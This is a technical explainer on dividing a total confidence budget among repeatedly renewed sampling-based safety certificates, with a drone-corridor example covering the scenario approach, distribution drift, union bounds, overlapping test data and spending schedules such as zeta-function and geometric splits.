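# Confidence budgets for safety certificates that are renewed over a long deployment

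## What a scenario certificate promises and why it is renewed

A sampling-based safety certificate is a statement that a controller will break its constraints with at most a small, stated probability. Engineers obtain it by exposing the controller to randomly drawn conditions, so there is always some chance that the statement is false. One certificate is rarely enough for a controller that runs for years, because conditions change and engineers have to compute new certificates from newer samples. Each new certificate has its own chance of being false. A confidence budget is the total chance of error that the operator will accept over the whole deployment, and a rule for dividing it among the certificates.

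A controller is a program that turns measurements into actions. An engineer may find one by optimization, for instance by choosing the few settings that minimize energy use, or by training a neural network. A delivery drone's controller, for example, has to keep the drone inside a flight corridor, and whether it succeeds depends on gusts that nobody can predict. A scenario is one random sample of this uncertainty, and its form varies with the application. In *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics* (2022), where the controller plans repeatedly over a short horizon, a scenario is a sequence of disturbances. In *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020), it is the whole collection of outside variables that define one run of the system. In the drone example, a scenario is the wind during one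 flight.

Write x for the controller, w for a scenario and P for the probability distribution of scenarios. The violation probability is then

$$V(x) = P\{w : x \text{ breaks its constraint under } w\}.$$

Garatti and Campi, in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, stress that the user cannot compute the risk directly, because it depends on a distribution that the user knows only in part or not at all. The scenario approach therefore uses samples to evaluate the risk.

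### Testing a finished controller

Suppose the drone's controller is fixed and the operator will tolerate a risk of ε = 0.05. The simplest procedure is to draw N independent scenarios, run the controller on each, and issue the certificate "V is at most ε" only if it never fails.

How could this go wrong? Only if V is in truth above ε and the controller passes anyway. It passes any one scenario with probability 1 − V, which is then less than 1 − ε, so it passes all N with probability below (1 − ε)^N. The operator therefore picks a confidence parameter β, the chance of error that is acceptable, and makes N large enough that

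$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta.$$

Solving for N gives ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)). *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) states the same count for a fixed design. With ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 269.3, so the drone needs 270 clean flights.

The risk level ε concerns the next flight. A drone with V = 0.04 leaves its corridor on one flight in 25, and its certificate is still true. The confidence parameter β concerns the 270 flights that the operator happened to draw. If by bad luck those flights were all calm, a poor controller could pass. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, likewise explain confidence as the probability of drawing a data set for which the bound holds. After the draw, the certificate is either right or wrong, and the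 operator cannot tell which from a clean record.

Even if a certificate is wrong, it is unlikely to be wrong by much. A controller with V = 0.1, twice the permitted level, passes 270 scenarios with probability 0.9^270, or about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

β bounds the probability that a given run of the test ends with a wrong certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. For example, a workshop that submits only bad controllers will seldom get a certificate, but every certificate it gets will be wrong.

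### Designing the controller from the samples

The argument above breaks down if the same scenarios helped to shape the controller, since a design with enough freedom can fit whatever sample it gets. Yet designing from samples is attractive, and it is what the scenario program does. It picks the cheapest design that meets the constraint in every one of N sampled scenarios:

$$\min_{x}\; c^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to } x \in X_{w_i},\; i=1,\dots,N.$$

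Here x is a list of d design variables, c gives their costs, and X_w is the set of designs that are acceptable under scenario w. These sets have to be convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. The standard guarantee dates from 2008, when Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the solution x* satisfies

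$$P^N\{V(x^*)>\varepsilon\} \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

If the sum is at most β, then V(x*) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the N scenarios.

The sum is the probability that an event of probability ε occurs at most d − 1 times in N independent trials. With a single design variable, it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the formula for the zero-failure test. With d variables, it equals the error bound of a test that allows a fixed controller up to d − 1 failures, so each additional design variable has the same effect on the bound as allowing one more failure.

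The proof shows why the bound depends on d. A scenario is a support constraint if deleting it would change the solution, and a convex program in d variables has at most d of these. The design satisfies the other scenarios even though they had no influence on it, so they act as a test. Campi and Garatti first treat problems in which exactly d scenarios always support the solution. For every such problem, the design obtained from d scenarios alone has V ≤ α with probability α^d. A design with V = α then satisfies the remaining N − d scenarios with probability (1 − α)^(N−d), and there are C(N, d) ways to choose the supporting scenarios. Integrating over all α above ε gives exactly the binomial sum. For every other convex problem, the sum is an upper bound.

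One worked example finds the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in the plane, which is an optimization problem in three variables. With confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, the strip holds at least 99% of the probability mass. An earlier bound from the same line of work is useless here because it gives 48.4 for the probability of error, and a probability cannot exceed 1. For ten variables, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵, the 2008 theorem requires 581 scenarios, while the earlier bound required 1,344. A zero-failure test at the same levels requires 225, but the controller must already be finished.

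The theorem also assumes that the program has a solution for every sample and that the solution is unique, though a tie-breaking rule can ensure uniqueness. Convexity is harder to satisfy. Gallo and colleagues note that for general non-convex programs, a sufficient sample size can't be set in advance, because the number of supporting scenarios may be as large as N. Training a neural network is non-convex and involves a very large number of variables, so a learned controller usually has to be certified through a test. *From Global to Local* (2026) is a mixed case, because it uses scenario optimization to verify the results of learned reachability analysis, which estimates the states a system can reach or the states from which it can stay safe.

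### Certificates that can be refused

The scenario program gives an a priori certificate. The engineer fixes ε and β, computes N, solves the program, and obtains the certificate whatever the sample contains, whereas a test-based certificate exists only if the controller passes the test.

Refusal is common, even for good controllers. A drone with V = 0.01 is five times safer than ε = 0.05 requires, but it completes 270 scenarios without a failure only 6.6% of the time. At V = 0.001, the figure is 76%. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a controller is unsafe. Alamo and colleagues relax the test by allowing a set number of failures in a larger sample. They also show why this can be necessary. If every available design has some positive violation probability, a procedure that allows no failures may keep rejecting candidates even though acceptable ones exist.

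When an engineer repairs a rejected controller and tries again, the new test needs new scenarios. In *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013) keep design samples and validation samples apart and redraw both in every round, because reusing them would break the independence that the proof relies on. Their algorithm also combines the two kinds of certificate: it solves small scenario programs and tests each solution, and if none passes, it ends with a program large enough to need no test.

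Newer scenario theory offers an a posteriori certificate, in which the engineer calculates the risk level ε from the data. The more scenarios turn out to support the solution, the higher the guaranteed upper bound on the risk. The method always gives a certificate, but ε may be 0.12 when the operator wanted 0.05. An operator who rejects anything above 0.05 is in effect using a test again, because the result can be a pass or a fail. This matters when accounting for errors because many methods in sequential statistics need a procedure with both possible outcomes, and an a priori certificate has only one.

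### How drift breaks the promise

These results hold for any P, but they require the scenarios to be independent and to come from the distribution that the controller will meet in service. Flights on the same calm afternoon are not independent, so 270 of them provide far less evidence than 270 independent flights would. The second requirement fails over a long deployment because winds change with the season, parts wear and customers move.

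*Available Guardrails* (2026) reports an example of this for a different kind of certificate, on classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. In the evaluation data, 6.25% of requests fell outside the system's scope. When that share rose to 30%, the precision of a stale policy dropped to 0.753. Exact reweighting brought it back up to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. Monitoring was a poor substitute for renewal. When the relation between requests and correct answers shifted by 2.5%, monitoring detected only 11.3% of the shift within 2,000 probes.

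To say anything provable about changed conditions, one has to limit the change. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) makes the point for scenario certificates: with no link between the old and new distributions, a provable guarantee is extremely hard to give. Several measures of distance can supply the link. The convenient one here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

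$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

"The drone leaves its corridor" is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most TV(P, Q) when P gives way to Q. Let P_t be the distribution at time t and V_t the violation probability under it. Drift is the movement of P_t, and the drift rate ρ is an upper bound on its speed, so that TV(P_s, P_t) ≤ ρ|t − s|. A controller with a correct certificate from time 0 then satisfies

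$$V_t \le \varepsilon + \rho t.$$

With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.001 per day, the bound on the risk rises to 0.08 after thirty days, while β does not change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) contains the same kind of result for conformal prediction, a related way of setting limits from calibration samples. There, a shift of size ρ adds ρ to the permitted failure probability and leaves the confidence over the calibration sample unchanged.

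An operator who wants V_t to stay below 0.05 can certify at a stricter level from the start, but only within limits. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), the guarantee becomes empty once the total variation shift reaches the permitted failure probability, which for the drone happens after fifty days. The calculation also depends on ρ, which somebody has to justify. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) cautions that a small deployment sample alone cannot bound the distance when the distribution is unrestricted, so in practice ρ will often be an engineering assumption.

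Drift can also weaken a certificate while engineers are still collecting the scenarios. Vertovec, Margellos and Prandini (2024), in *Finite sample learning of moving targets*, study a yes-or-no labelling that changes between samples and apply their results to automatic emergency braking. Their error bound is ε + 4μ, where μ is an upper bound on the average probability that an older label disagrees with the present one. More samples reduce ε but not 4μ. Drift weakens the zero-failure test less. If the scenarios come from distributions at an average distance D from the present one, a pass supports only V ≤ ε + D. A fleet that logs ten flights a day takes 27 days to collect 270, and at ρ = 0.001 per day the age of the data adds a little over 0.013 to the risk level.

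Sometimes the controller itself changes the distribution. In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) study cases where people respond to what the operator has deployed, such as attackers who adapt to a filter on a language model. A certificate computed from data gathered before a redesign may therefore be out of date as soon as the redesign goes live. Zhu and Han draw new scenarios under the current deployment in every round.

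### Recertification and the guarantee for the whole deployment

The remedy for drift is to recertify, computing a new certificate from newer samples for the same controller or a redesigned one. Unless stated otherwise, the worked examples assume that the operator can draw fresh scenarios of present conditions, either from an up-to-date simulator or from a fleet large enough to supply them quickly.

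At attempt k = 1, 2, 3, ..., the controller is x_k, the distribution is P_k, and V_k is the violation probability of x_k under P_k. W_k is the event that the procedure issues a wrong certificate at attempt k, meaning one issued although V_k > ε. A wrong certificate is false from the start. A certificate that was true in March but no longer describes the drone in June is instead stale, which fresh samples or an allowance for drift can fix.

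Each attempt has its own confidence parameter β_k, with Pr(W_k) ≤ β_k. The operator of a long deployment usually wants more than that. The deployment-wide guarantee is

$$\Pr(W_1 \cup W_2 \cup W_3 \cup \cdots) \le \beta,$$

or in words, with probability at least 1 − β no certificate issued during the whole deployment is wrong. Setting every β_k equal to β does not in general achieve this, because the chance of at least one wrong certificate can grow with every renewal.

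## How the chance of a wrong certificate adds up

Suppose that the drone's operator recertifies K times and gives every certificate the same confidence parameter β. Let M be the number of wrong certificates among the K. Whenever at least one certificate is wrong, M is at least 1, so the probability of that event cannot exceed the expected value of M. That expected value is the sum of the individual error probabilities:

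$$\Pr(W_1\cup\dots\cup W_K)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[M]\;=\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(W_k)\;\le\;K\beta.$$

This is the union bound. The derivation makes no assumption about how one error relates to another, so the bound holds whether the certificates come from separate data or from largely the same flights. If the errors are independent and each has probability exactly β, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-\beta)^K.$$

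Daily renewal for ten years means K = 3,650 certificates:

| β per certificate | Union bound | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.65 | 0.974 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0365 | 0.0358 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00365 | 0.00364 |

At β = 10⁻³, the union bound exceeds 1 and so gives no information, while the exact chance of a wrong certificate is 97%. At 10⁻⁶, both are about 0.0036. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, do the same arithmetic for a question-answering service whose operator keeps replacing the language model. If each of 100 independent certificates has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 0.9941. If the operator instead splits a total of 5% evenly among them, that chance drops to about 0.049.

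Independence makes so little difference because the union bound overstates the risk only by counting some histories more than once. A history with two wrong certificates adds 2 to M when it should add 1. If errors are independent, both certificates in a given pair are wrong with probability β². There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the overcount is at most about K²β²/2, which is a fraction Kβ/2 of the bound Kβ. When Kβ is 1%, the bound therefore overstates the risk by at most half a percent of that 1%.

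The Šidák correction, which relies on independence, makes each share 2.6% larger when a total of 5% is spread over many certificates. This would save the drone about half a flight per test. Tian and Ramdas (2019) study long sequences of statistical tests in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, and they also found the improvement negligible in their simulations.

### How close the bound comes to the truth

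In one class of a priori certificates, each certificate is wrong as often as β allows, so the true chance of at least one wrong certificate can come close to Kβ. Suppose the engineer sets the width of the drone's corridor to the largest deviation in 270 flights, which is a scenario program with one design variable. If deviations have a continuous distribution, there is a width that exactly 5% of flights exceed. The certificate is wrong when all 270 flights stay inside that width, which has probability 0.95^270, or 9.67 × 10⁻⁷. If the engineer resets the corridor every day from 270 fresh flights, the chance of at least one wrong certificate over ten years is 0.00352, against a union bound of 0.00353.

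The same happens with more variables whenever exactly d scenarios always support the solution, which is the case Campi and Garatti treat first. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, calls such programs fully supported. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) derives an exact law of the same form for problems with a fixed number of boundary scenarios. In these cases the error probability does not depend on the distribution of the winds or on what happened before. With fresh samples each time, the errors are then independent, and 1 − (1 − β)^K is exact.

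*A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) points out that the bound is conservative for every convex program that is not fully supported. In one of his examples, Calafiore computes a control input for an uncertain linear system from 2,000 scenarios, checks it on 63,000 others, and starts again if it fails. For a fully supported program, he would expect 9.64 rounds on average. The average over 100 runs was 1.27, so the designs were good far more often than the bound guaranteed.

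For test-based certificates, the slack depends on the controller. A test can produce a wrong certificate only on a day when V exceeds ε. If the drone is within its limit on 3,600 of the 3,650 days, only the other 50 contribute to the sum. Even those contribute almost nothing if V is far above ε, since the test then nearly always ends in a refusal. Tian and Ramdas trace the slack in ordinary statistical tests to the same two causes, and some rules for returning unused budget exploit them.

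### Overlapping data

A fleet that makes ten flights a day cannot supply 270 new ones every morning, so the operator will probably test the controller on the latest 270. Consecutive daily tests then share 260 flights. The union bound still holds, provided that each test taken alone errs with probability at most β. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which deals with certificates for changes that an AI system proposes to a formal specification, also uses a union bound for overlapping samples instead of assuming independence.

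The errors now come in clusters. For a fixed controller with V just above 0.05, in winds that do not change, each daily test still passes with probability 9.67 × 10⁻⁷, so the expected number of wrong certificates in ten years is still 0.0035. But if a lucky run of flights lets the controller pass today, it will probably pass tomorrow too. A new cluster begins only if the current window contains no failures and the ten flights that just dropped out of it included at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.95^10, or 0.40, for those ten flights. The chance of at least one wrong certificate is therefore about 0.0014, which is 40% of the union bound. A cluster lasts two and a half days on average.

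More overlap makes the union bound looser. If the operator repeats the test after every flight, the bound rises tenfold to 0.035, but the actual chance of a wrong certificate rises only to 0.0018.

In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) run overlapping tests on a simulated robot to certify the safety margin that its controller keeps. In most of their settings, they start new tests every 50 steps while unfinished ones continue on the same observations. With a total budget of 20%, wrong certificates occurred in at most 2.5% of the maze runs. The overlap may explain some of this gap, but the individual tests are also conservative.

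### What does break the bound

It is easy to get Kβ wrong by setting β below a test's true error probability or by setting K below the true number of attempts.

An operator might keep no schedule and instead watch the flight log, issuing a single certificate as soon as 270 flights in a row are clean. For a controller with V just above 0.05, the chance that such a run occurs at some point in ten years is the 0.0018 calculated above, about 1,800 times the β = 10⁻⁶ of a single test. The chance is higher because the operator is ready to issue a certificate after any of about 36,500 flights, so each flight is another opportunity to issue a wrong one.

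Choosing the controller using the test samples also raises the chance of a wrong certificate. Alamo and colleagues show that if n candidates are tested on the same samples, the chance that any unacceptable one passes can be up to n times as large as for a single candidate. A workshop that tries 1,000 settings on the same 270 flights and submits one that passes can claim only β = 10⁻³. Training a neural network on the samples amounts to searching so many candidates that this correction gives no useful bound.

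Collecting fresh samples avoids the problem. Dubey and Huo prove that an operator who picks a configuration before collecting calibration data doesn't need to correct for the alternatives considered along the way. They also simulated an operator who swaps in a smaller language model but calibrates it on the old model's scores. The target was for at most 10% of answer sets to omit the right answer, but 15.4% did, compared with 8.9% after calibration on fresh data from the new model.

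Uncounted attempts also add to the chance of a wrong certificate. An engineer who redesigns and retests until something passes, and reports only the last test, leaves out the earlier chances for a bad controller to pass. The sequential scheme of Alamo and colleagues gives every attempt its own share of the budget, including those that end in refusal. Dubey and Huo require the same even for certificates that the operator computes and discards, and *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* permits repeated attempts only if additional error is allocated for them.

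Calafiore analyses what happens if one keeps trying without dividing a budget. Suppose that each attempt passes with probability p and produces a wrong pass with probability q, and that attempts are independent. The procedure stops at the first pass, so it ends with a wrong certificate with probability

$$q+(1-p)q+(1-p)^2q+\dots=\frac{q}{p}.$$

If one attempt in ten passes, the chance that the final certificate is wrong is ten times the chance that a single attempt produces a wrong pass. For the workshop that submits only bad controllers, q = p, so the final certificate is certain to be wrong.

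Specialists can disagree about whether a published guarantee contains such a mistake. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* that an earlier verification method uses the same β at several stages of inference without dividing it. They think its guarantee needs further justification because the failure probability of the whole system could exceed β.

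### When the data decide the schedule

Operators rarely know in advance how many certificates they will need. They may want to renew after a storm, a repair or a redesign, and to choose the next share of the budget based on what has happened. The union bound allows this if each certificate's error probability holds given everything the operator knew beforehand.

Let H_{k−1} stand for everything observed before attempt k. From it, the operator decides whether to make the attempt, which controller to certify, how many scenarios to draw, and what share β_k to spend. Only then does the operator draw the scenarios. If there is no k-th attempt, β_k is zero. The two conditions are

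$$\Pr(W_k\mid H_{k-1})\le\beta_k\quad\text{for every }k,\qquad \sum_{k\ge1}\beta_k\le\beta\quad\text{in every history.}$$

From these it follows that

$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_{k\ge1}W_k\Big)\le\sum_{k\ge1}\Pr(W_k)=\sum_{k\ge1}\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(W_k\mid H_{k-1})\big]\le\sum_{k\ge1}\mathbb{E}[\beta_k]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\beta_k\Big]\le\beta.$$

The first step is the union bound, which also holds for infinitely many events. The second averages the conditional error probability over all possible histories, and the third applies the first condition. Exchanging the sum and the expectation is valid because no share is negative, and the last step applies the second condition. The proof does not require independence, and the number of attempts can be random. Dubey and Huo use this conditional union bound in their guarantee.

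The proof would still hold if the shares summed to β only on average over histories, but an operator sees only one history and can check the sum only for that one.

Fresh samples ensure the first condition. Given H_{k−1}, the controller under test is fixed and the new scenarios are independent of the past, so the usual calculation for a single test applies. The same argument covers a priori certificates. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) tune a simulated robot arm through a sequence of experiments. At each experiment they solve a small scenario program with new scenarios, giving later programs smaller shares of the budget. The scenarios are independent across experiments, but they use only the union bound to add up the errors.

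Overlapping windows fail the first condition. After 260 clean flights, a controller with V just above 0.05 has a 0.60 probability of completing the next ten without a failure, so the conditional chance of a wrong certificate is also 0.60. An operator with overlapping windows can safely use dates and shares fixed in advance, but cannot safely choose them based on the log. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) makes the same distinction for statistical tests. Error levels fixed in advance can be added under any dependence, while levels that depend on earlier results require each test to be valid given those results. Trakas and colleagues avoid this problem by starting tests at fixed times and using only observations made after each test starts.

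### Three ways to measure the errors

The deployment-wide guarantee limits the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. An operator might instead care about the expected number of wrong certificates or the expected time spent under one. Suppose certificate k stays in force for a period L_k, which the operator fixes before drawing the samples for that certificate. The expected time under a wrong certificate is then at most the sum of L_k β_k.

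The three measures respond very differently to the frequency of renewal. Suppose that errors are independent, each with probability 10⁻³, and the deployment lasts ten years:

| | Daily renewal (3,650 certificates) | Quarterly renewal (40 certificates) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any wrong certificate | 0.974 | 0.039 |
| Expected number of wrong certificates | 3.65 | 0.04 |
| Expected days under a wrong certificate | 3.65 | 3.65 |

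More frequent renewal produces more errors, but each lasts for a shorter time, so the expected time under a wrong certificate does not change. With a constant β of 0.001, a thousandth of the deployment passes under a wrong certificate on average, however long the deployment is, but the chance of at least one error approaches 1 as it gets longer. When certificates rely on overlapping data, their errors cluster, which reduces the chance of at least one error. Clustering does not change the expected number of errors or the expected time under a wrong certificate, because both are sums of individual probabilities.

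The time calculation depends on fixing L_k in advance. Suppose a test allows a few failures, and the operator leaves a certificate in force for longer when its test had none. A bad controller that gets through the test without a failure by luck then also keeps its wrong certificate for longer.

An operator may need only a constant β if the harm is roughly proportional to the time spent under wrong certificates. The deployment-wide guarantee makes more sense if one wrong certificate could lead to irreversible harm, or if someone has to vouch for the whole series.

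### Violations under correct certificates

All three measures concern the certificates, and a drone with a correct certificate still leaves its corridor now and then. If V = ε and flights are independent, the chance of at least one violation in T flights is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With ε = 0.05 and T = 100, this probability is 0.994. The arithmetic is the same as for 100 certificates at 5% each, but here the 5% is the risk on each flight, and changing β does not reduce it.

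Over a long deployment, these permitted violations can far outnumber any that wrong certificates cause. At ten flights a day, the drone makes 36,500 flights in ten years, and correct certificates at ε = 0.05 permit an average of 1,825 violations. With daily renewal at β = 10⁻³, about 36 flights take place under a wrong certificate. Even if all of them ended in violations, they would add only 2% to the total.

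The two risks also grow at different rates, because β accumulates with each new certificate and ε with each flight. Wu and colleagues intend their one-step certificate for repeated use while a system runs. While the operator relies on the same certificate, its β counts once, but the permitted risk recurs at every step. Dubey and Huo likewise note that calibration errors count only once if the operator changes nothing, however long the deployment lasts.

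Trakas and colleagues combine both risks in a single bound. Either some certificate is wrong, which has probability at most β, or the risk at each step is at most ε given everything that happened before. The probability that the robot leaves its safe set within T steps is therefore at most

$$\beta+1-(1-\varepsilon)^{T-n_0},$$

where n₀ is the number of initial steps during which the robot has to rely on a cautious margin known to be safe. Because their certificates limit the risk given the past, the steps need not be independent. The bound is of little use at the settings of their maze experiments, however. With ε = 0.30 and β = 0.20, it exceeds 1 five steps after the initial period, and even with β = 0 it would reach 0.97 after ten.

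An operator who wants a long run without violations has to reduce ε itself. For the drone to have at most a 1% chance of any violation in ten years, ε would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. A zero-failure test at that level with β = 10⁻⁶ requires some 50 million flights without a violation, and the fleet would need more than 13,000 years to fly them.

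## Ways to divide the budget among certificates

Reducing β takes far fewer additional scenarios than reducing ε, because the number of scenarios in a zero-failure test grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. The same is true of scenario programs, and *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) notes that the confidence parameter can therefore be tightened with few extra ones. This makes it practical for an operator to split a small budget into thousands of shares.

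The way the operator cuts it still makes a difference. If certificate k gets the share β_k of a total β, then

$$\ln\frac{1}{\beta_k}=\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+\ln\frac{\beta}{\beta_k}.$$

The first term applies even if a single certificate uses the whole budget. The second term comes from dividing the budget, and we can call it the logarithmic penalty of the share. For the drone's test at ε = 0.05, each unit of this penalty adds about 20 clean flights. To compare schedules over a long run, suppose the operator renews every hour with scenarios from a simulator, which makes 8,760 certificates in a year.

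### A known number of certificates

If the operator knows that there will be K certificates, the obvious choice is to divide the budget equally, with β_k = β/K. For every certificate, ln(1/β_k) then exceeds ln(1/β) by ln K, which is 9.1 for a year of hourly renewal. No other division gives a smaller average increase. The logarithm is concave, so the average of ln β_k is at most the logarithm of the average β_k, and the average β_k is at most β/K.

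K must be at least as large as the number of certificates the operator will issue. An operator who plans for one year of hourly renewals has no budget left for certificate 8,761. Overestimating K does much less harm, because multiplying K by ten adds only ln 10, or about 2.3, to the penalty of ln K on each certificate. Setting K to one million covers 114 years of hourly renewals with a penalty of only 13.8.

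An operator can give the k-th of K certificates a share of the budget equal to k^(−a) divided by the sum of j^(−a) for j from 1 to K. Any exponent a works because the sum has finitely many terms. An exponent of zero splits the budget equally, and one between 0 and 1 mildly favours the early certificates. A negative exponent favours the late ones, which might suit a drone whose ageing parts make its last years the most dangerous.

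### An unknown number of certificates

A schedule for a deployment with no fixed end has to give a share β_k to every certificate k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and the shares must sum to at most β. Shares that shrink towards zero can still fail this condition. With β_k = β/k, the total is 9.7β after one year of hourly renewal and 12β after ten, and it eventually passes any limit. If errors are independent and certificate k is wrong with probability exactly β_k, the chance that no certificate is ever wrong is the product of all the factors 1 − β_k. That product is at most exp(−Σβ_k), so it is zero when the sum is infinite.

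Any exponent above one solves the problem. The sum of 1/k^a over all k is then a finite number ζ(a), the value of the Riemann zeta function at a, and the schedule is

$$\beta_k=\frac{\beta}{\zeta(a)\,k^{a}}.$$

For a = 2, ζ(2) = π²/6, so β_k = 6β/(π²k²). The first certificate gets 61% of the budget and the second 15%. For a = 1.1, ζ(a) is about 10.6, so the first certificate gets only 9%, but the later shares shrink more slowly.

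A schedule can come even closer to β/k, whose sum diverges, by making the shares proportional to 1/((k+1) ln²(k+1)). These terms have a finite sum, about 2.11 over k ≥ 1, because the integral of 1/(x ln² x) is −1/ln x, which stays bounded as x grows. Trakas and colleagues use this logarithmic schedule for the tests that certify their robot's safety margin.

Geometric schedules multiply the share by a fixed ratio r at each renewal, so that β_k = β(1 − r)r^(k−1). With r = 1/2, the first certificate gets half the budget and the second a quarter. This is unsuitable for a long deployment because ln(β/β_k) grows by 0.69 with every certificate. A ratio very close to one works much better. With r = 1 − 1/K, the operator spreads most of the budget roughly evenly over the first K certificates and keeps the rest for later ones, and ln(β/β_k) is only about ln K + 1 at the K-th.

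The table gives the logarithmic cost ln(β/β_k) of the first certificate, of the last one in the first year, and of the last one in the tenth year:

| Schedule | β_k/β | k = 1 | k = 8,760 | k = 87,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split over one year | 1/8,760 | 9.1 | 9.1 | nothing left |
| Exponent 0.1 over one year | k^(−0.1)/3,926 | 8.3 | 9.2 | nothing left |
| Exponent 2 | 6/(π²k²) | 0.5 | 18.7 | 23.3 |
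| Exponent 1.1 | k^(−1.1)/10.58 | 2.4 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| Logarithmic | 1/(2.11(k+1) ln²(k+1)) | 0.7 | 14.2 | 17.0 |
| Geometric, r = 1/2 | 2^(−k) | 0.7 | 6,072 | 60,720 |
| Geometric, r = 1 − 1/8,760 | (1 − r)r^(k−1) | 9.1 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Yearly blocks | 6/(π²j²) × 1/8,760 in year j | 9.6 | 9.6 | 14.2 |

If the shares never increase, the first k of them are all at least as large as β_k. So kβ_k is at most β, and ln(β/β_k) is at least ln k. At k = 8,760 this minimum is 9.1, which the equal split attains. The other schedules exceed the minimum in order to be able to continue past that point. The excess is 3.3 for exponent 1.1, 5.2 for the logarithmic schedule and 9.6 for exponent 2.

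The exponent that gives certificate K the largest share of the budget is roughly 1 + 1/ln K, so 1.1 is close to the best choice for a year of hourly renewal. The logarithmic schedule eventually gives larger shares than any fixed exponent above one, but it permanently overtakes exponent 1.1 only after more than 10²⁹ certificates.

The yearly blocks in the last row combine the two approaches. The operator gives year j the share 6β/(π²j²) and divides it equally among that year's certificates. From about the tenth day of the first year, each certificate's share is larger than under the logarithmic schedule. The operator has to know how many certificates there will be each year, but not how many years the drone will fly.

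### Spending schedules in control design

Control engineers needed such schedules for a different task, the search for an acceptable controller. An algorithm proposes a candidate, tests it on fresh samples and, if it fails, proposes another, and nobody knows in advance how many attempts the search will take. Alamo and colleagues define a failure function as a sequence μ(1), μ(2), ... of numbers between 0 and 1 whose sum is at most 1. Test k draws M_k samples and allows m_k failures, with M_k large enough that

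$$\sum_{i=0}^{m_k}\binom{M_k}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{M_k-i}\;\le\;\beta\,\mu(k).$$

Suppose candidate k is bad, with V above ε. It fails on each fresh sample with probability V, and a larger V makes m_k or fewer failures less likely. It therefore passes with a probability below the sum on the left, which is at most βμ(k). Adding these probabilities over all k gives at most β. The proof holds however the algorithm finds its candidates, and the permitted number of failures can differ from test to test.

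Alamo and colleagues suggest setting μ(k) to 1/(ζ(a)k^a). They show that two earlier testing schemes are special cases that allow no failures, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 1.1. The guarantee is the same for every exponent a above 1, so they recommend choosing the exponent that keeps the number of samples small.

Small shares have a second drawback: they require longer zero-failure tests, which are harder to pass even for a good controller. Suppose the drone has V = 0.01 and the total budget is β = 0.01. With exponent 2, the drone has a 37% chance of passing the first hourly test and a 1% chance of passing the last one of the year. With the equal split, the chance is 7% for every test. Alamo and colleagues construct an example in which the best available design has V = 0.074 and the tolerated risk is ε = 0.1. For β = 10⁻⁴ and exponent 1.1, the chance of passing even one of a million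 zero-failure tests is below 2% by their bound. They address this by letting the permitted number of failures grow with k.

Chamanbaz and colleagues limit the number of attempts. They reserve half the budget for the last attempt, a large scenario program that needs no test, and divide the other half among the earlier tests. Because the number of tests is finite, they can replace the zeta function with a finite sum and use exponents below one. In their numerical comparisons, an exponent of 0.1, which divides that half almost equally, was nearly optimal for a wide range of attempt limits. It required 5% to 15% fewer test samples than an earlier bound based on the zeta function. *A Statistical Learning Theory Approach for Uncertain Linear and Bilinear Matrix Inequalities* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2013) reports a reduction of up to 30% for a related algorithm.

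These savings depend on how long the search lasts. The second paper simulates a robot joint with a limit of 10,000 attempts. At ε = 0.05, the search ended after 8.6 attempts on average and never took more than 19. With exponent 0.1 and that limit, the logarithmic term for the ninth attempt is 8.6. With exponent 2 and no limit, it would be 4.9, and exponent 2 keeps the term smaller for the first 63 attempts. Large early shares are therefore better for a search that usually succeeds quickly. A nearly equal split is better for an operator who recertifies for years and will work through the whole schedule.

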